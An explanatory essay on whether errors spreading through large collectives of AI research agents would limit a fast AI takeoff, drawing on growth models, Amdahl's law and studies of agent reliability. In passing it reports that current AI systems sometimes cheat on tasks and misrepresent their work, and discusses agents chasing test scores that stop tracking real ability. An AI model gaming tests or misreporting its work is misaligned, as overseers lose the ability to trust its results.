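# Do accumulating errors limit how much parallel AI researchers can speed up AI progress?

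## What the argument about accumulating errors claims

AI companies use AI agents for part of the research that goes into better AI systems. Agents are language models that work on a task over many steps, using tools such as a code interpreter. Once a company has trained one capable agent, it can run many copies at the same time. If the copies can do what human AI researchers do, the company gains a research staff far larger than any it could hire, and that staff can work on its own successor. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability at research to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months or a few years.

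One objection to a fast takeoff is that errors could spread through a research collective, where many agents work at once and use one another's results, including the wrong ones. Finding and removing the errors might then offset whatever the extra agents add. Whether this would prevent a fast takeoff or only slow it depends on how the loss changes as the collective grows.

### Why the number of copies matters

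Training a frontier model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that the hardware used to train such a model could then run probably hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words per second, and many millions within a few years. For comparison, Tom Davidson, a senior fellow at Forethought, puts the number of top human researchers behind the biggest AI innovations at perhaps "double digits" in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. But Forethought acknowledges that early systems might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand experts.

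*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 about a fictional company named OpenBrain, illustrates the idea with numbers. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3, which in the scenario are equivalent to 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each sped up 30 times. That equals the labour of 1.5 million top coders, but the company's algorithms improve only four times faster than they would without AI. By September, OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and thinks at about 50 times human speed, and its algorithms improve about 50 times faster.

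AI has started to speed up AI progress at real companies. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses that estimate to attribute a 1.7-fold acceleration to AI, which is five months ahead of the scenario.

The speedup is how many times faster research advances than it would without the added agents. It differs from the effective scale, which is the number of fully productive, error-free researchers that would advance research as fast as the collective does. If 10,000 agents lose half their work to mistakes and have no other losses, their effective scale is 5,000. Economists use growth models to study how much speedup a given number of researchers brings.

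### The four premises

The error argument has four premises:

1. Agents make mistakes.
2. Other agents build on those mistakes.
3. Checking is costly or unreliable.
4. The resulting loss, as a share of the collective's work, grows with the number of agents.

Few people would dispute that agents make mistakes. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively estimates that, as of March 2026, agents succeeded half the time on easy-to-check software engineering tasks that would take a person between a month and several years. It also estimates that the task length they could manage with 90 percent reliability was much lower. A collective that assigns long tasks therefore has to expect many failures, including some that look like successes.

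The point of having a collective of AI agents is that they can build on each other's results. Forethought lists the ability to combine the results of each experiment with all the others as one advantage of abundant AI labour, but wrong results can spread between agents the same way.

Verification is any work done to find out whether a result is correct, whether by a proof checker, by running code or by judgement. The verification overhead is the share of a collective's effort that goes into checking instead of producing. A checker can miss errors or reject correct work. Recall is the share of the errors present that a checker finds. For a checker that passes or rejects whole results, misses can instead be stated as a false-positive rate, the share of wrong results that it accepts (a "positive" here is a pass). In *AI 2027*, people need several days to double-check what Agent-3 does in one.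 Agents can check instead, but copies of one model may miss the same errors. Torres (2026), in *No. 036* of the newsletter The Hallway Track, reports that for one team in a protein-design competition, a separate reviewer agent helped but did not guarantee correctness, because the agents shared assumptions. Mistakes that several agents make together for a reason like this are called correlated errors.

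### How one bug reaches many agents

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a collective is looking for cheaper ways to train small language models. One agent writes a script that scores a trained model on 1,000 test questions and adds it to the shared code library. The script has a bug that drops a question from the count, instead of marking it wrong, when the model's answer breaks off partway. The agent tests the script on a model that finishes all its answers, sees the correct score and moves on.

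Another agent then tests a training recipe that happens to make models stop partway through hard questions. Its model finishes 600 of 1,000 answers and gets 480 right, so its true score is 48 percent. The script divides 480 by 600 and reports 80 percent, compared with 70 percent for the old recipe. The agent posts this as an improvement. Forty agents adopt the new recipe as their starting point, and several of them abandon good ideas of their own because those scored only 75 percent. One agent writes a note explaining why the recipe works. Another agent doubts the result, but reruns the experiment with the shared script and gets 80 percent again.

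Correcting the script takes a minute, but working out which results relied on it takes much longer, and researchers may never return to the ideas they abandoned. The doubter's rerun couldn't catch the bug because it used the same faulty script. Reading fifty raw answers would probably have exposed it.

Agents sometimes catch a mistake before anyone builds on it. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Arai, 2026) describes agents whose first experiment on spins in diamond agreed with their theory. Repeated reference measurements showed that the signal was drifting during data collection, so the agents treated the result as inconclusive and revised the measurement protocol without relaxing their acceptance criteria. The revised experiment also supported the theory, so the reference measurements kept the agents from relying on bad evidence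 rather than from reaching a false conclusion. The invented collective had no such check on its first results.

### Proportional cost or ceiling

A proportional loss takes the same share of output however many agents there are. A ceiling is a level that output cannot exceed, no matter how many agents are added. The invented figures below show how much the two differ and include an intermediate case.

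| Agents | Effective scale if errors always take 40% | Effective scale if the surviving share halves with each tenfold increase | Effective scale under a ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 60 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 300 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 6,000 | 1,500 | 909 |
| 100,000 | 60,000 | 7,500 | 990 |

If the loss is proportional, a company can make up for it by running two-thirds more copies. In the intermediate case, errors destroy more than 92 percent of the work of 100,000 agents, but every tenfold increase in agents still multiplies the effective scale by five. In the case with a ceiling, going from 10,000 agents to 100,000 adds the equivalent of 81 researchers. So a ceiling requires the surviving share of work to shrink about as fast as the number of agents rises, and a loss that grows more slowly than that isn't enough.

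The other three premises cannot produce this by themselves. Suppose each agent makes one serious mistake in every 20 working days, and the collective spends five days of labour finding and repairing it. A quarter of all labour then goes on errors. That share is the same for 100 agents as for 100,000, because the number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of agents available to repair them. So even if mistakes are frequent, spread widely and take a lot of labour to catch, they still use up a fixed share of the labour as agents are added.

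A bug in the shared script affects more agents in a bigger collective, but the share of work lost stays the same, so the script is not a counterexample. If each user loses one day in a hundred, the collective loses 1 percent of its work whether it has 100 agents or 10,000. The share rises only if each agent runs into more bugs as the collective grows. Suppose every agent contributes one tool, everyone uses every tool, and one tool in a hundred contains a bug of this size. Among 100 agents, each agent loses one day in a hundred. Among 10,000, each agent meets a hundred such bugs and loses all hundred days. No sensible collective would work like that, and most researchers use a small part of what their colleagues produce. Growth can also reduce the share lost, because a bug in a script with more users is more likely to be found, and one repair fixes it for all of them. The fourth premise therefore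 depends mainly on how much each agent relies on the rest and how that changes with size.

A fixed number of checkers can also limit progress. If the "several days" a person needs to check one day of an agent's work in *AI 2027* means three, then 300 human checkers can clear 100 agent-days of work per day, whether the company runs 1,000 agents or 200,000. If nobody may build on unchecked work, progress can't go faster than that. The scenario's passage is more about whether people can trust Agent-3 than about bugs, but the same arithmetic applies. OpenBrain gets around the limit by having an older model, Agent-2, help supervise, which works only as far as Agent-2 can follow what Agent-3 does.

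A ceiling supports the objection only if it is low and stays low as the models improve. A ceiling of 1,000 researchers would rule out most of what the scenario describes, but a ceiling of ten million would rule out none of it. The ceiling also depends on the error rate and on how work is checked, and the collective is building better models, which may make fewer errors or catch more of them.

### Four other brakes

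At least four things besides errors slow down large research collectives, and arguments about takeoff often confuse them with errors. One way to tell them apart is that all four would still slow down a collective that never made a mistake.

Duplicated work is the simplest limit on the gains from parallel research. If two agents independently find the same correct improvement, it counts only once. Economists call this the "stepping on toes" effect, and copies of a single model could be especially prone to it because they share the same knowledge and habits.

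Coordination also takes time, because somebody has to divide up the work, keep the others informed and combine the results. In *AI 2027*, large organisations built from copies of Agent-2 are not very effective. How much agents need to communicate is partly an empirical question. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, reports a twelve-week study in which 936 agents from 35 laboratories exchanged around 9,500 messages, or about ten each. That is very little by human standards, but each agent mostly wrote its own study, and they had no shared product to assemble.

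The limit on AI progress that takeoff writers discuss most is scarce computing power for experiments. *AI 2027* gives it as the reason Agent-4's vast labour force achieves "only" a fiftyfold gain, and Davidson, in the interview with Transformer, called limited compute the strongest objection to a takeoff driven by software alone. The role of compute also makes real data harder to interpret. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that computing power for experiments is a likely driver of Anthropic's recent acceleration, which would mean that AI labour accounts for less of it.

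Some research steps must also happen in order. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, guess that an AI better than the best human coders would make the coding part of AI research about 100 times faster but the research as a whole only about five times faster. Experiments would still have to run, and people would still have to discuss the results and choose what to try next. Demirer, in *Writing vs shipping code*, found a similar pattern in ordinary software work. In data on more than 100,000 developers, autonomous coding agents raised the number of code changes by 180 percent, projects by 50 percent and releases by 30 percent. The paper attributes the shrinking gains to human bottlenecks in production. Some of that human work may well be review, so verification overhead could explain part of the pattern.

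Diminishing returns are also a separate problem from accumulating errors. Research can get harder as the easy discoveries run out, however many researchers there are. Skeptics such as Naam (2026) rely on this argument in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*.

The factors that slow research also interact, sometimes to the collective's advantage. A buggy experiment wastes computing power, so errors do more damage when computing power is scarce. But when experiments are the bottleneck, agents have spare time that they can spend on checking. Forethought suggests using abundant AI labour to remove bugs and subtle design flaws before an experiment runs. A large verification overhead might then slow research very little, because the labour had no better use. Running the agents also takes computing power, but in *AI 2027*'s scenario for June 2027 it uses 6 percent of OpenBrain's total, compared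 with 25 percent for experiments.

### What evidence bears on each premise

Tasks with known answers provide the clearest evidence of how often agents make mistakes. Records of agents at work also help, but they show only the mistakes somebody found. In the first laboratory of the study that Maier describes, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, 32 times in all. Those numbers are a lower bound on the errors, and they also suggest that agents catch some of their errors unprompted.

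To find out whether agents build on each other's mistakes, researchers can plant an error in one agent's work and follow it through the group, or they can trace real results backwards. The 936 agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them, and such records make tracing feasible.

How well checking works depends on how many errors a checker misses, how much correct work it rejects and how many resources it uses relative to the work it checks, all of which will differ between fields. Most experiments in the 936-agent study used language models small enough that anyone could check a result by running the code. A training run that occupies a data centre for months can't be checked so easily, so success with small models may overstate how well checking would work on larger ones.

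The premise that the loss grows with scale is the hardest to test. An experimenter has to run collectives of different sizes, with the same model, kind of task and checks, and measure the share of work that errors destroy in each. A single collective of 1,000 agents, however well documented, shows the loss at only one size. A fall in output per agent as the group grows is not enough evidence either, because duplicated work, coordination and a shortage of computing power can all cause it. The experimenter has to trace the missing output to wrong results, or remove the errors and see whether the output recovers.

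## Takeoff skeptics, growth models and the replies

Very few people have published the error argument as a whole. Most skeptics of a fast takeoff rely on another limit on AI progress, though parts of the error argument appear in their work. Economists' growth models can include a loss from errors, but the models in this debate don't measure one.

### Few skeptics argue from errors

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define an "intelligence explosion" as AI compressing years of AI progress into months or less. They discuss four frictions that could hold it back: diminishing returns, limited compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and steps that take a long time. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. They mention that current systems sometimes cheat on tasks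 and misrepresent their work, but they don't list wrong results spreading between agents as a friction.

Researchers inside AI companies have first raised worries other than accumulating errors. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five of them considered a scenario in which each employee was replaced by 30 digital copies that thought 30 times faster. The interviewers' first takeaway was that compute for experiments would probably be a bottleneck.

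Jacqueline Cartier, a corporate and legislative strategist, comes close to stating the error version in the Washington Examiner's *Self-improvement or self-deception?* (2026). Cartier argues that AI systems increasingly learn from other AI systems' output and check one another's work. When they also write the code for their successors, their approximations become assumptions in the next system, and later systems end up built on hallucinations. Cartier thus states the premises that agents make mistakes and build on them. But Cartier is concerned that people will lose oversight, and makes no claim about how fast research would go or whether the problem gets worse with more agents.

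*When AI Builds Itself* (2026), a blog post about "recursive self-improvement and the problem of drift", treats takeoff as a question about how much each round of self-improvement adds. Progress explodes if the gain per round doesn't shrink, and levels off if it shrinks fast enough. Errors that accumulate from round to round would be one reason for the gain to shrink. Another reason the post gives, which would apply even without errors, is that research needs compute as well as thinking.

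### Lambert on loss and repetition

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert comes closest to the premise that the loss grows with the number of agents. In his 2026 Interconnects article *Lossy self-improvement*, he accepts that models already help build their successors. But a runaway process, he argues, would require that the loop is closed, that each generation brings a bigger improvement than the last, and that the loop keeps running without losing efficiency. He expects friction to break all three conditions, so that progress looks more linear than exponential in hindsight. The more compute and agents are put on a problem, he writes, "the more loss and repetition shows up."

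Most of the supporting argument is about repetition and supervision. Copies of similar models draw on the same set of solutions, so 10,000 of them won't have 10,000 different ideas and will duplicate work. People also have to direct them. Lambert points out that one researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents, that some people can still get more out of 30 or 40, and that hardly anyone could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks a day. This is a real limit for as long as people assign the tasks, but it has nothing to do with errors.

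Lambert also argues that agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's average error on test text, but that a model with a better score is not always more useful. He attributes more than 90 percent of the difficulty of post-training (the stage that turns a raw model into a usable product) to gaining the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, especially without making the model worse at other tasks. This bears on the error argument because an agent that reports a gain on one test and misses the damage elsewhere has produced a wrong result that other agents may adopt.

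Readers of Interconnects raised three good objections. One noted that Redwood Research had found agents to be strong at work that is easy to check, and suggested that companies could add many agents there without much friction. Another asked whether the friction is permanent or will fade as models get better at dividing up research. A third thought "lossy" was the wrong word, because it suggests that self-improvement makes some things better and others worse, while most of the essay describes bottlenecks. Lambert answered that the idea needed a name to catch on. The third reader has a point, since the essay gives reasons to expect repetition but little evidence of loss.

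Lambert had already argued against *AI 2027* in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*. Both essays draw on Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", a form of diminishing returns in which each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. Believers in a fast takeoff often reply by considering a cut in research effort instead. Chan and colleagues note that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or ten times slower, so a large increase in their number or speed ought to matter too. This argument is reasonable for the first few multiples of the current staff, but weaker at a thousand times, because a lab may need most of its current researchers and still gain little from a million more.

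### Amdahl's law

Lambert illustrates the limit on parallel agents with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer architecture. If workers can share out a fraction p of a job and the rest has to happen in sequence, then n workers finish the job faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

If agents can split 95 percent of a research project among themselves, 100 agents finish it about 17 times faster than one, and 10,000 agents about 20 times faster. The speedup can never exceed 20 times, because the other 5 percent takes the same time however many agents there are.

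Critics have used the same reasoning against the takeoff forecast by Kokotajlo and Lifland, in which AI multiplies the pace of research by 5 at first and later by 25, 250 and 2,000. Besides running experiments, building a better model involves collecting and cleaning data, designing tests, looking after training runs and talking to experts in particular fields. If AI is superb at 190 of 200 such activities but no help with the other ten, and those ten make up 1 percent of the work, research can't go more than 100 times faster. For a 2,000-fold speedup, the activities AI can't help with could make up at most 0.05 percent of the work.

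The main reply is that, at the "superhuman AI researcher" stage, the forecast assumes an AI that can do whatever the best human researcher does, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. That leaves no important task that only humans can do. The speed matters as well as the number of copies, because if each agent works 30 times faster than a person, even a task that can't be divided gets done 30 times sooner. Waiting for experiments would still hold the agents back, but that is the familiar compute bottleneck.

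This reply is correct, but it shifts the disagreement to when such an AI will be built. If the forecast only counts an AI as a superhuman researcher once it has no weak spots, building one may take longer than the forecast allows, especially for messy tasks with no clear test of success. Until then, a company has many fast agents that are bad at some part of the job. If they choose poor experiments, they may add very little, however fast they are. Running more agents can sometimes make up for their lower quality, for example by keeping the best of many attempts, but only if somebody can tell which attempt is best.

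Amdahl's law assumes that workers make no errors. Errors would reduce the speedup most if repairing them added to the part of the work that can't be divided. In the example above, suppose one lead agent has to sort out conflicting results before the project can continue, and this doubles the sequential part from 5 to 10 percent of the original job. The maximum speedup would fall from 20 to about 10.

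### Reed on a datacenter that can't grade itself

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) argues that automating AI research won't quickly produce a system that is superhuman at everything. His objection is about measurement and draws on Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. An AI collective cut off from the world could aim only for its own tests, and its scores could keep rising after its real abilities had stopped improving.

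The argument starts from the claim that AI systems get good at what they can practise. Code is unusual because the text is the work, and the internet is full of it. For most other jobs, the internet has descriptions and advice instead of records of people doing them. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary without any games. The collective also couldn't easily make its own practice material, because it couldn't judge success at tasks it doesn't yet understand. Reed asks how one version of Claude could tell whether its new algorithm had made the next version better at becoming president if its only evidence were a test called something like "become president".

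The essay's best evidence comes from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems with automatic grading. Reed reports that the projects' human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that the automatic graders accept. (The false-positive rate, which is the share of bad solutions that the graders accept, could be higher or lower.) So even in software, where checking is relatively easy, a collective that relied on the automatic grades would keep a lot of poor work.

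Reed anticipates three replies. Future systems might learn from far fewer examples, but that won't help if the relevant examples don't exist. They might practise in simulations, but no simulation contains the preferences that customers reveal only once they have the product. Or the collective might invent a system that learns on the job as well as a person does, which could then leave the datacenter without preparation and catch up quickly. Reed doubts that the collective could choose between learning methods without a varied set of real problems to try them on. Reed's last answer seems the weakest, since a method that learns quickly in many artificial settings might well do so in a real one.

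Chan and colleagues accept part of the argument. They write that agents doing AI research can make a change, observe the result and see what speeds up their own progress, whereas advances in a field such as biology might depend on slower and more expensive feedback from the world. This fits Reed's view of code. On their account, the objection mostly doesn't apply to AI research itself.

A misleading test works much like the faulty scoring script in the invented collective, but Reed's version can create a real limit, because a million agents have no more information about what customers want than a thousand do. That limit applies only to abilities the collective can't test, and a company can raise it by deploying its models outside the company, as AI companies already do.

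### The growth equation

Economists describe the same disagreements with a single equation. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to explain long-run growth, and several authors have since applied it to AI. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it as

Ȧ = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology. In many AI models it stands for efficiency, meaning how much AI labour a company gets from a given amount of compute.
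- Ȧ ("A-dot") is how fast A is rising.
- L is the number of researchers, human or AI.
- δ (delta) is how productive each researcher is.
- λ (lambda), the parallelization exponent, is at most 1. Below 1, doubling the researchers less than doubles progress, because they duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate.
- β (beta) is greater than 0 and measures how much harder new ideas are to find as technology advances.

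If the exponent λ is 0.4, which is pessimistic by the standards of this debate, 50 times as many workers make progress only 50^0.4, or about 4.8, times as fast. Doubling the pace of research takes almost six times as many workers. Making each worker faster doesn't have this penalty, because it adds no workers to get in each other's way. A company with 50 times the workers, each 50 times as fast, would make progress about 240 times as fast if nothing else held it back. Treating the same company as having 2,500 times the workers would give a speedup of only about 23. This distinction matters for *AI 2027*, whose agents are both more numerous and faster than people.

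Even when λ is low, adding workers always increases progress, with no upper limit. With λ at 0.4, 100,000 times as many workers produce 100 times the progress.

AI changes the equation because A now affects L. A company with a fixed amount of compute, C, can run C × A researchers, so every gain in efficiency adds to the research staff. Putting C × A in place of L gives

Ȧ = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

If the exponent on A is exactly 1, technology grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time. Growth is explosive, with each doubling coming sooner than the one before, only if the exponent exceeds 1. This happens when λ is greater than β, meaning that extra researchers add progress faster than ideas get harder to find. With λ at 0.4 and β at 0.3, each doubling takes about 7 percent less time than the last. If that continued forever, A would become infinite after about 15 times the length of the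 first doubling. With β at 0.5 instead, each doubling would take about 7 percent longer than the last.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. The equation may fit a period of very rapid growth and then stop fitting as some limit approaches. The continuous version also leaves out that self-improvement happens in rounds. A company has to design, train and deploy one model before that model can help with the next, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the time per round shrinks towards zero. In an old thought experiment by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, computing speed first doubles in two years. AI researchers running on the faster machines then double it again in one year, then in six months, and so on, so it becomes infinite after four years. Real rounds probably have a minimum length.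 Ord finds it plausible that progress would speed up as machines took over, settle into a much faster exponential, and finally level off.

### How close the estimates are to the threshold

Economists call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort, and an explosion requires it to exceed 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If the ratio stayed in that range after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

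Those estimates depend heavily on the role of compute. A summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives a calculation based on growth rates at an AI company. Accounting for compute bottlenecks in that calculation cuts the returns to about a third of their original value, which puts them below 1.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to the equation for a different reason. If L simply adds up units of research labour, then enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, the output from a unit of compute on tasks that AI can do, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Both have to improve fast enough for an explosion, because being very good at one doesn't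 make up for the other. The estimated returns are 1.07 for efficiency (95 percent range 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). An explosion occurred in 49 percent of the simulations.

In Tadepalli's model, λ multiplies both returns, so lowering λ by about 7 percent would bring the central estimate for efficiency below the threshold of 1.

### Where errors would enter

None of these models has a separate term for errors. They relate total progress to total research effort, so λ and δ include any past losses from mistakes along with duplication, coordination and everything else that affects them. But the equation can show how different kinds of error loss would affect progress. The figures below are invented. They use λ = 0.4, β = 0.3 and the three kinds of loss from the earlier comparison of a proportional loss and a ceiling.

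| Loss from errors | What changes in the equation | Time for each doubling of A |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 7% shorter than the last |
| Always 40% of the work | L becomes 0.6 × L, which slows progress by 18% | 7% shorter than the last |
| Surviving share halves with each tenfold increase in agents | λ falls from 0.4 to 0.28 | About 1% longer than the last |
| Ceiling on effective scale, once reached | L^λ stops rising | 23% longer than the last |

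A proportional loss works like a lower δ. It slows everything by the same factor and can't turn an explosion into a slowdown. Losing 40 percent of the labour also slows progress by less than 40 percent, because labour has diminishing returns.

The intermediate loss lowers λ without capping the effective scale. Here it brings λ below β, so progress slows instead of accelerating. Errors can therefore prevent an explosion in this model without imposing a cap, if they grow fast enough to close the gap between λ and β, which may be small. With β at 0.2, the same loss would not prevent the explosion.

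A fast takeoff could still happen without an explosion in this sense. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches experts at similar running costs, one company's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies employ now. A thousandfold increase in workers would make progress about 16 times as fast if λ is 0.4, and about 7 times as fast if λ is 0.28. That one-time jump could bring several years of progress in one year, even if the pace declined afterwards.

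A more general form of Ord's model subtracts a damping term that starts small and eventually cancels all growth. One possible cause of the damping is the strain of a larger and more complex system, which could stop progress long before AI reached any physical limit. Accumulated mistakes would be one such strain, although Ord doesn't mention them or estimate the size of the term. Errors could also lengthen each round of improvement if a company had to wait for checks to finish before starting the next.

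Estimates of λ from historical data don't settle how large any of these effects would be. Human researchers also make mistakes and build on them, so those estimates already reflect any slowdown this causes. The error argument holds only if accumulating errors slow agents more than people as their numbers grow. That might happen if copies of one model share the same blind spots, but agents might also do better than people because they can keep complete records and read all of one another's work. λ would fall if agents spent a larger share of their effort on checking as their numbers grew.

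### Trammell's missing parameter

Phil Trammell, the head of economics at the research organisation Epoch AI, thinks the standard equation overstates how much large collectives can speed up progress. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that it allows progress to be as fast as you like if you add enough researchers. But no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

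Trammell's solution is to add "parallelization technology", the tools and methods that let people or agents divide work, do it at the same time and combine the results. Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many agents on one project, are an example. The amount of useful research labour is then the smaller of the labour available and the amount that current methods can absorb. This limits the collective at any given moment, but research can raise the limit.

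What happens after full automation depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves. If it improves at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the standard results hold. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, only later. If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may permanently speed up progress without making progress accelerate indefinitely. Trammell still thinks automation will probably produce an explosion. He suggests that switching from people to AI could greatly increase, in a one-time jump, how many researchers can work together, because new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs immediately.

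Sharing the same knowledge also has a drawback. Trammell calls the lack of variety among today's AI copies "a severe limitation". Even if every copy of a model were as smart as Einstein, their biases would be highly correlated, and a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Einstein resisted parts of the theory that Bohr defended, so the example also shows that researchers with the same wrong conviction can't correct one another. Trammell expects the problem to shrink, because developers can alter a neural network far more easily than a brain and could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

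Nobody knows how fast parallelization technology improves, and Trammell says researchers have barely studied it. In one proposed experiment, researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model called NanoGPT more efficiently, and measure how far each group gets in a fixed time. The fixed time helps distinguish the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of the problem. The researchers could find the point at which extra agents mostly repeat work or get in each other's way, then test whether better coordination tools change that point.

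NanoGPT is convenient because anyone can rerun the training and time it. But such easy checking, as with the small models in the 936-agent study, might make large collectives look more effective than they would be on work that is harder to check. To separate the effect of errors from those of duplication and coordination, the experimenters could add a second set of runs, with the same numbers of agents, in which someone corrects each result before the other agents can use it.

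## How errors build up in a collective

Simple probability models describe how one mistake leads to another, which the growth equation doesn't. They help show when the loss from errors grows in proportion to the size of a collective and when it grows faster. The numbers in the worked examples below are invented.

### Chains of dependent steps

Suppose a task has n steps, an agent gets each one right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the result. If the steps fail independently of each other, the chance of success is

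p^n

An agent that is 99 percent reliable at each step gets through 100 steps only 37 percent of the time.

If a check after every step catches and repairs nine errors in ten, the error rate per step falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, and the chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37 percent to 90 percent. Over 1,000 steps, the chance falls back to 37 percent, because ten times as many steps cancel out the tenfold cut in the error rate.

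For the same reason, small gains in reliability greatly increase the length of the tasks an agent can finish. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row, and raising its reliability to 99.9 percent increases that to 693 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues that tests made of short tasks can make progress look slow even while the length of task a model can finish is growing exponentially.

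Real agents roughly follow the formula. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared three kinds of curve across 36 combinations of model and task, and a p^n curve fit best in 28. In the rest, success stayed high up to a certain length and then dropped sharply. Steps also don't always fail independently. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found that models made more mistakes when their context already contained their own earlier mistakes. Making the models larger didn't solve this, but letting them reason before answering reduced it.

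The formula contains the length of the chain but not the number of agents. If each agent works through its own 100-step chain, 63 percent of the chains fail, whether there are 100 agents or 100,000. The number of failed chains grows in proportion to the number of agents, but the share that fails rises only if the chains get longer as the collective grows.

This could happen when agents combine their work. Suppose they merge results in groups of ten, then merge those merged results in groups of ten, and so on, and each merge has a 10 percent chance of spoiling all the work that went into it. A collective of 100 agents needs two layers of merging and keeps 81 percent of its work, while a million agents need six layers and keep 53 percent. This is a mild version of the intermediate case between a proportional loss and a ceiling, since every tenfold increase in agents still multiplies the effective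 scale by nine. The loss would be far worse if each agent supplied one part of a system that worked only if every part did. With 1,000 agents and parts that are 99 percent reliable, the system would work about once in 23,000 attempts, unless somebody tested the parts first.

Voting can prevent errors from building up even over a very long series of steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system that splits a task into single steps and has a language model answer each one repeatedly until one answer leads by a set number of votes. If each vote is right 99 percent of the time and the votes are independent, a lead of two votes per step gives a 99 percent chance of completing 100 steps without an error, and a lead of four gives the same chance for a million steps. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the number of votes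 needed per step rises very slowly as tasks get longer.

*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model from coding theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable channels. With the right cross-checks, errors shrink to a floor near zero instead of building up with the depth of the network. But the model assumes sound checks and doesn't cover debates between agents, where one may be persuasive but wrong. Voting has a similar weakness, because it only helps on steps where the model's most common answer is right. When that answer is wrong, more votes make it more likely to win.

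### The half-life of an AI agent

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applied the chain model to METR's data on 170 tasks, mostly in software, cybersecurity and machine learning. METR had recorded how long each task takes a person and how often AI agents complete it. Ord found that the results fit a constant chance of failure for each minute a person would need to do the task. Each agent would then have a half-life, and one with a half-life of an hour would complete half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 6 percent of four-hour tasks. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are made up of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents at the time were poor at recovering from mistakes.

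Two details didn't fit a constant failure rate very well. A constant rate implies that the tasks an agent completes 80 percent of the time are about a third as long as those it completes half the time, but METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found them to be only a sixth to a quarter as long. People also did better on long tasks than a constant rate would predict. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, which implies 6 percent at 12 hours, but they completed more than 20 percent at that length.

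Hamilton (2026) then refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate change during a task. Its shape parameter is 1 if the rate is constant and below 1 if the rate falls. The parameter was below 1 for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. This result persuaded Ord to drop the assumption of a constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). Ord added that nobody knows the length of task that an agent can complete 99 percent of the time. The Weibull curve and METR's own curve fit the data about equally well, but the Weibull estimate of that length is a twentieth of the estimate from METR's curve.

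However, the failure rate can drop over time even if agents don't become more reliable as they work. If half of all tasks have a 10 percent chance of failure per hour and the other half have a 50 percent chance, the average failure rate is 30 percent in the first hour. By the second hour, many attempts at the harder tasks have failed, so the average among the remaining attempts drops to 24 percent, although neither kind of task has become safer. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

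In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proved that curves like METR's can never rule out a failure rate that rises within each task. Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative because they help separate hard tasks from bad luck. In METR's repeated attempts, Zhao found no evidence of a falling rate, and found signs of a rising one for several of the strongest models. The signs of a rising rate depend on which tasks the analysis includes, and on the assumption that the opening steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps would be in a short task.

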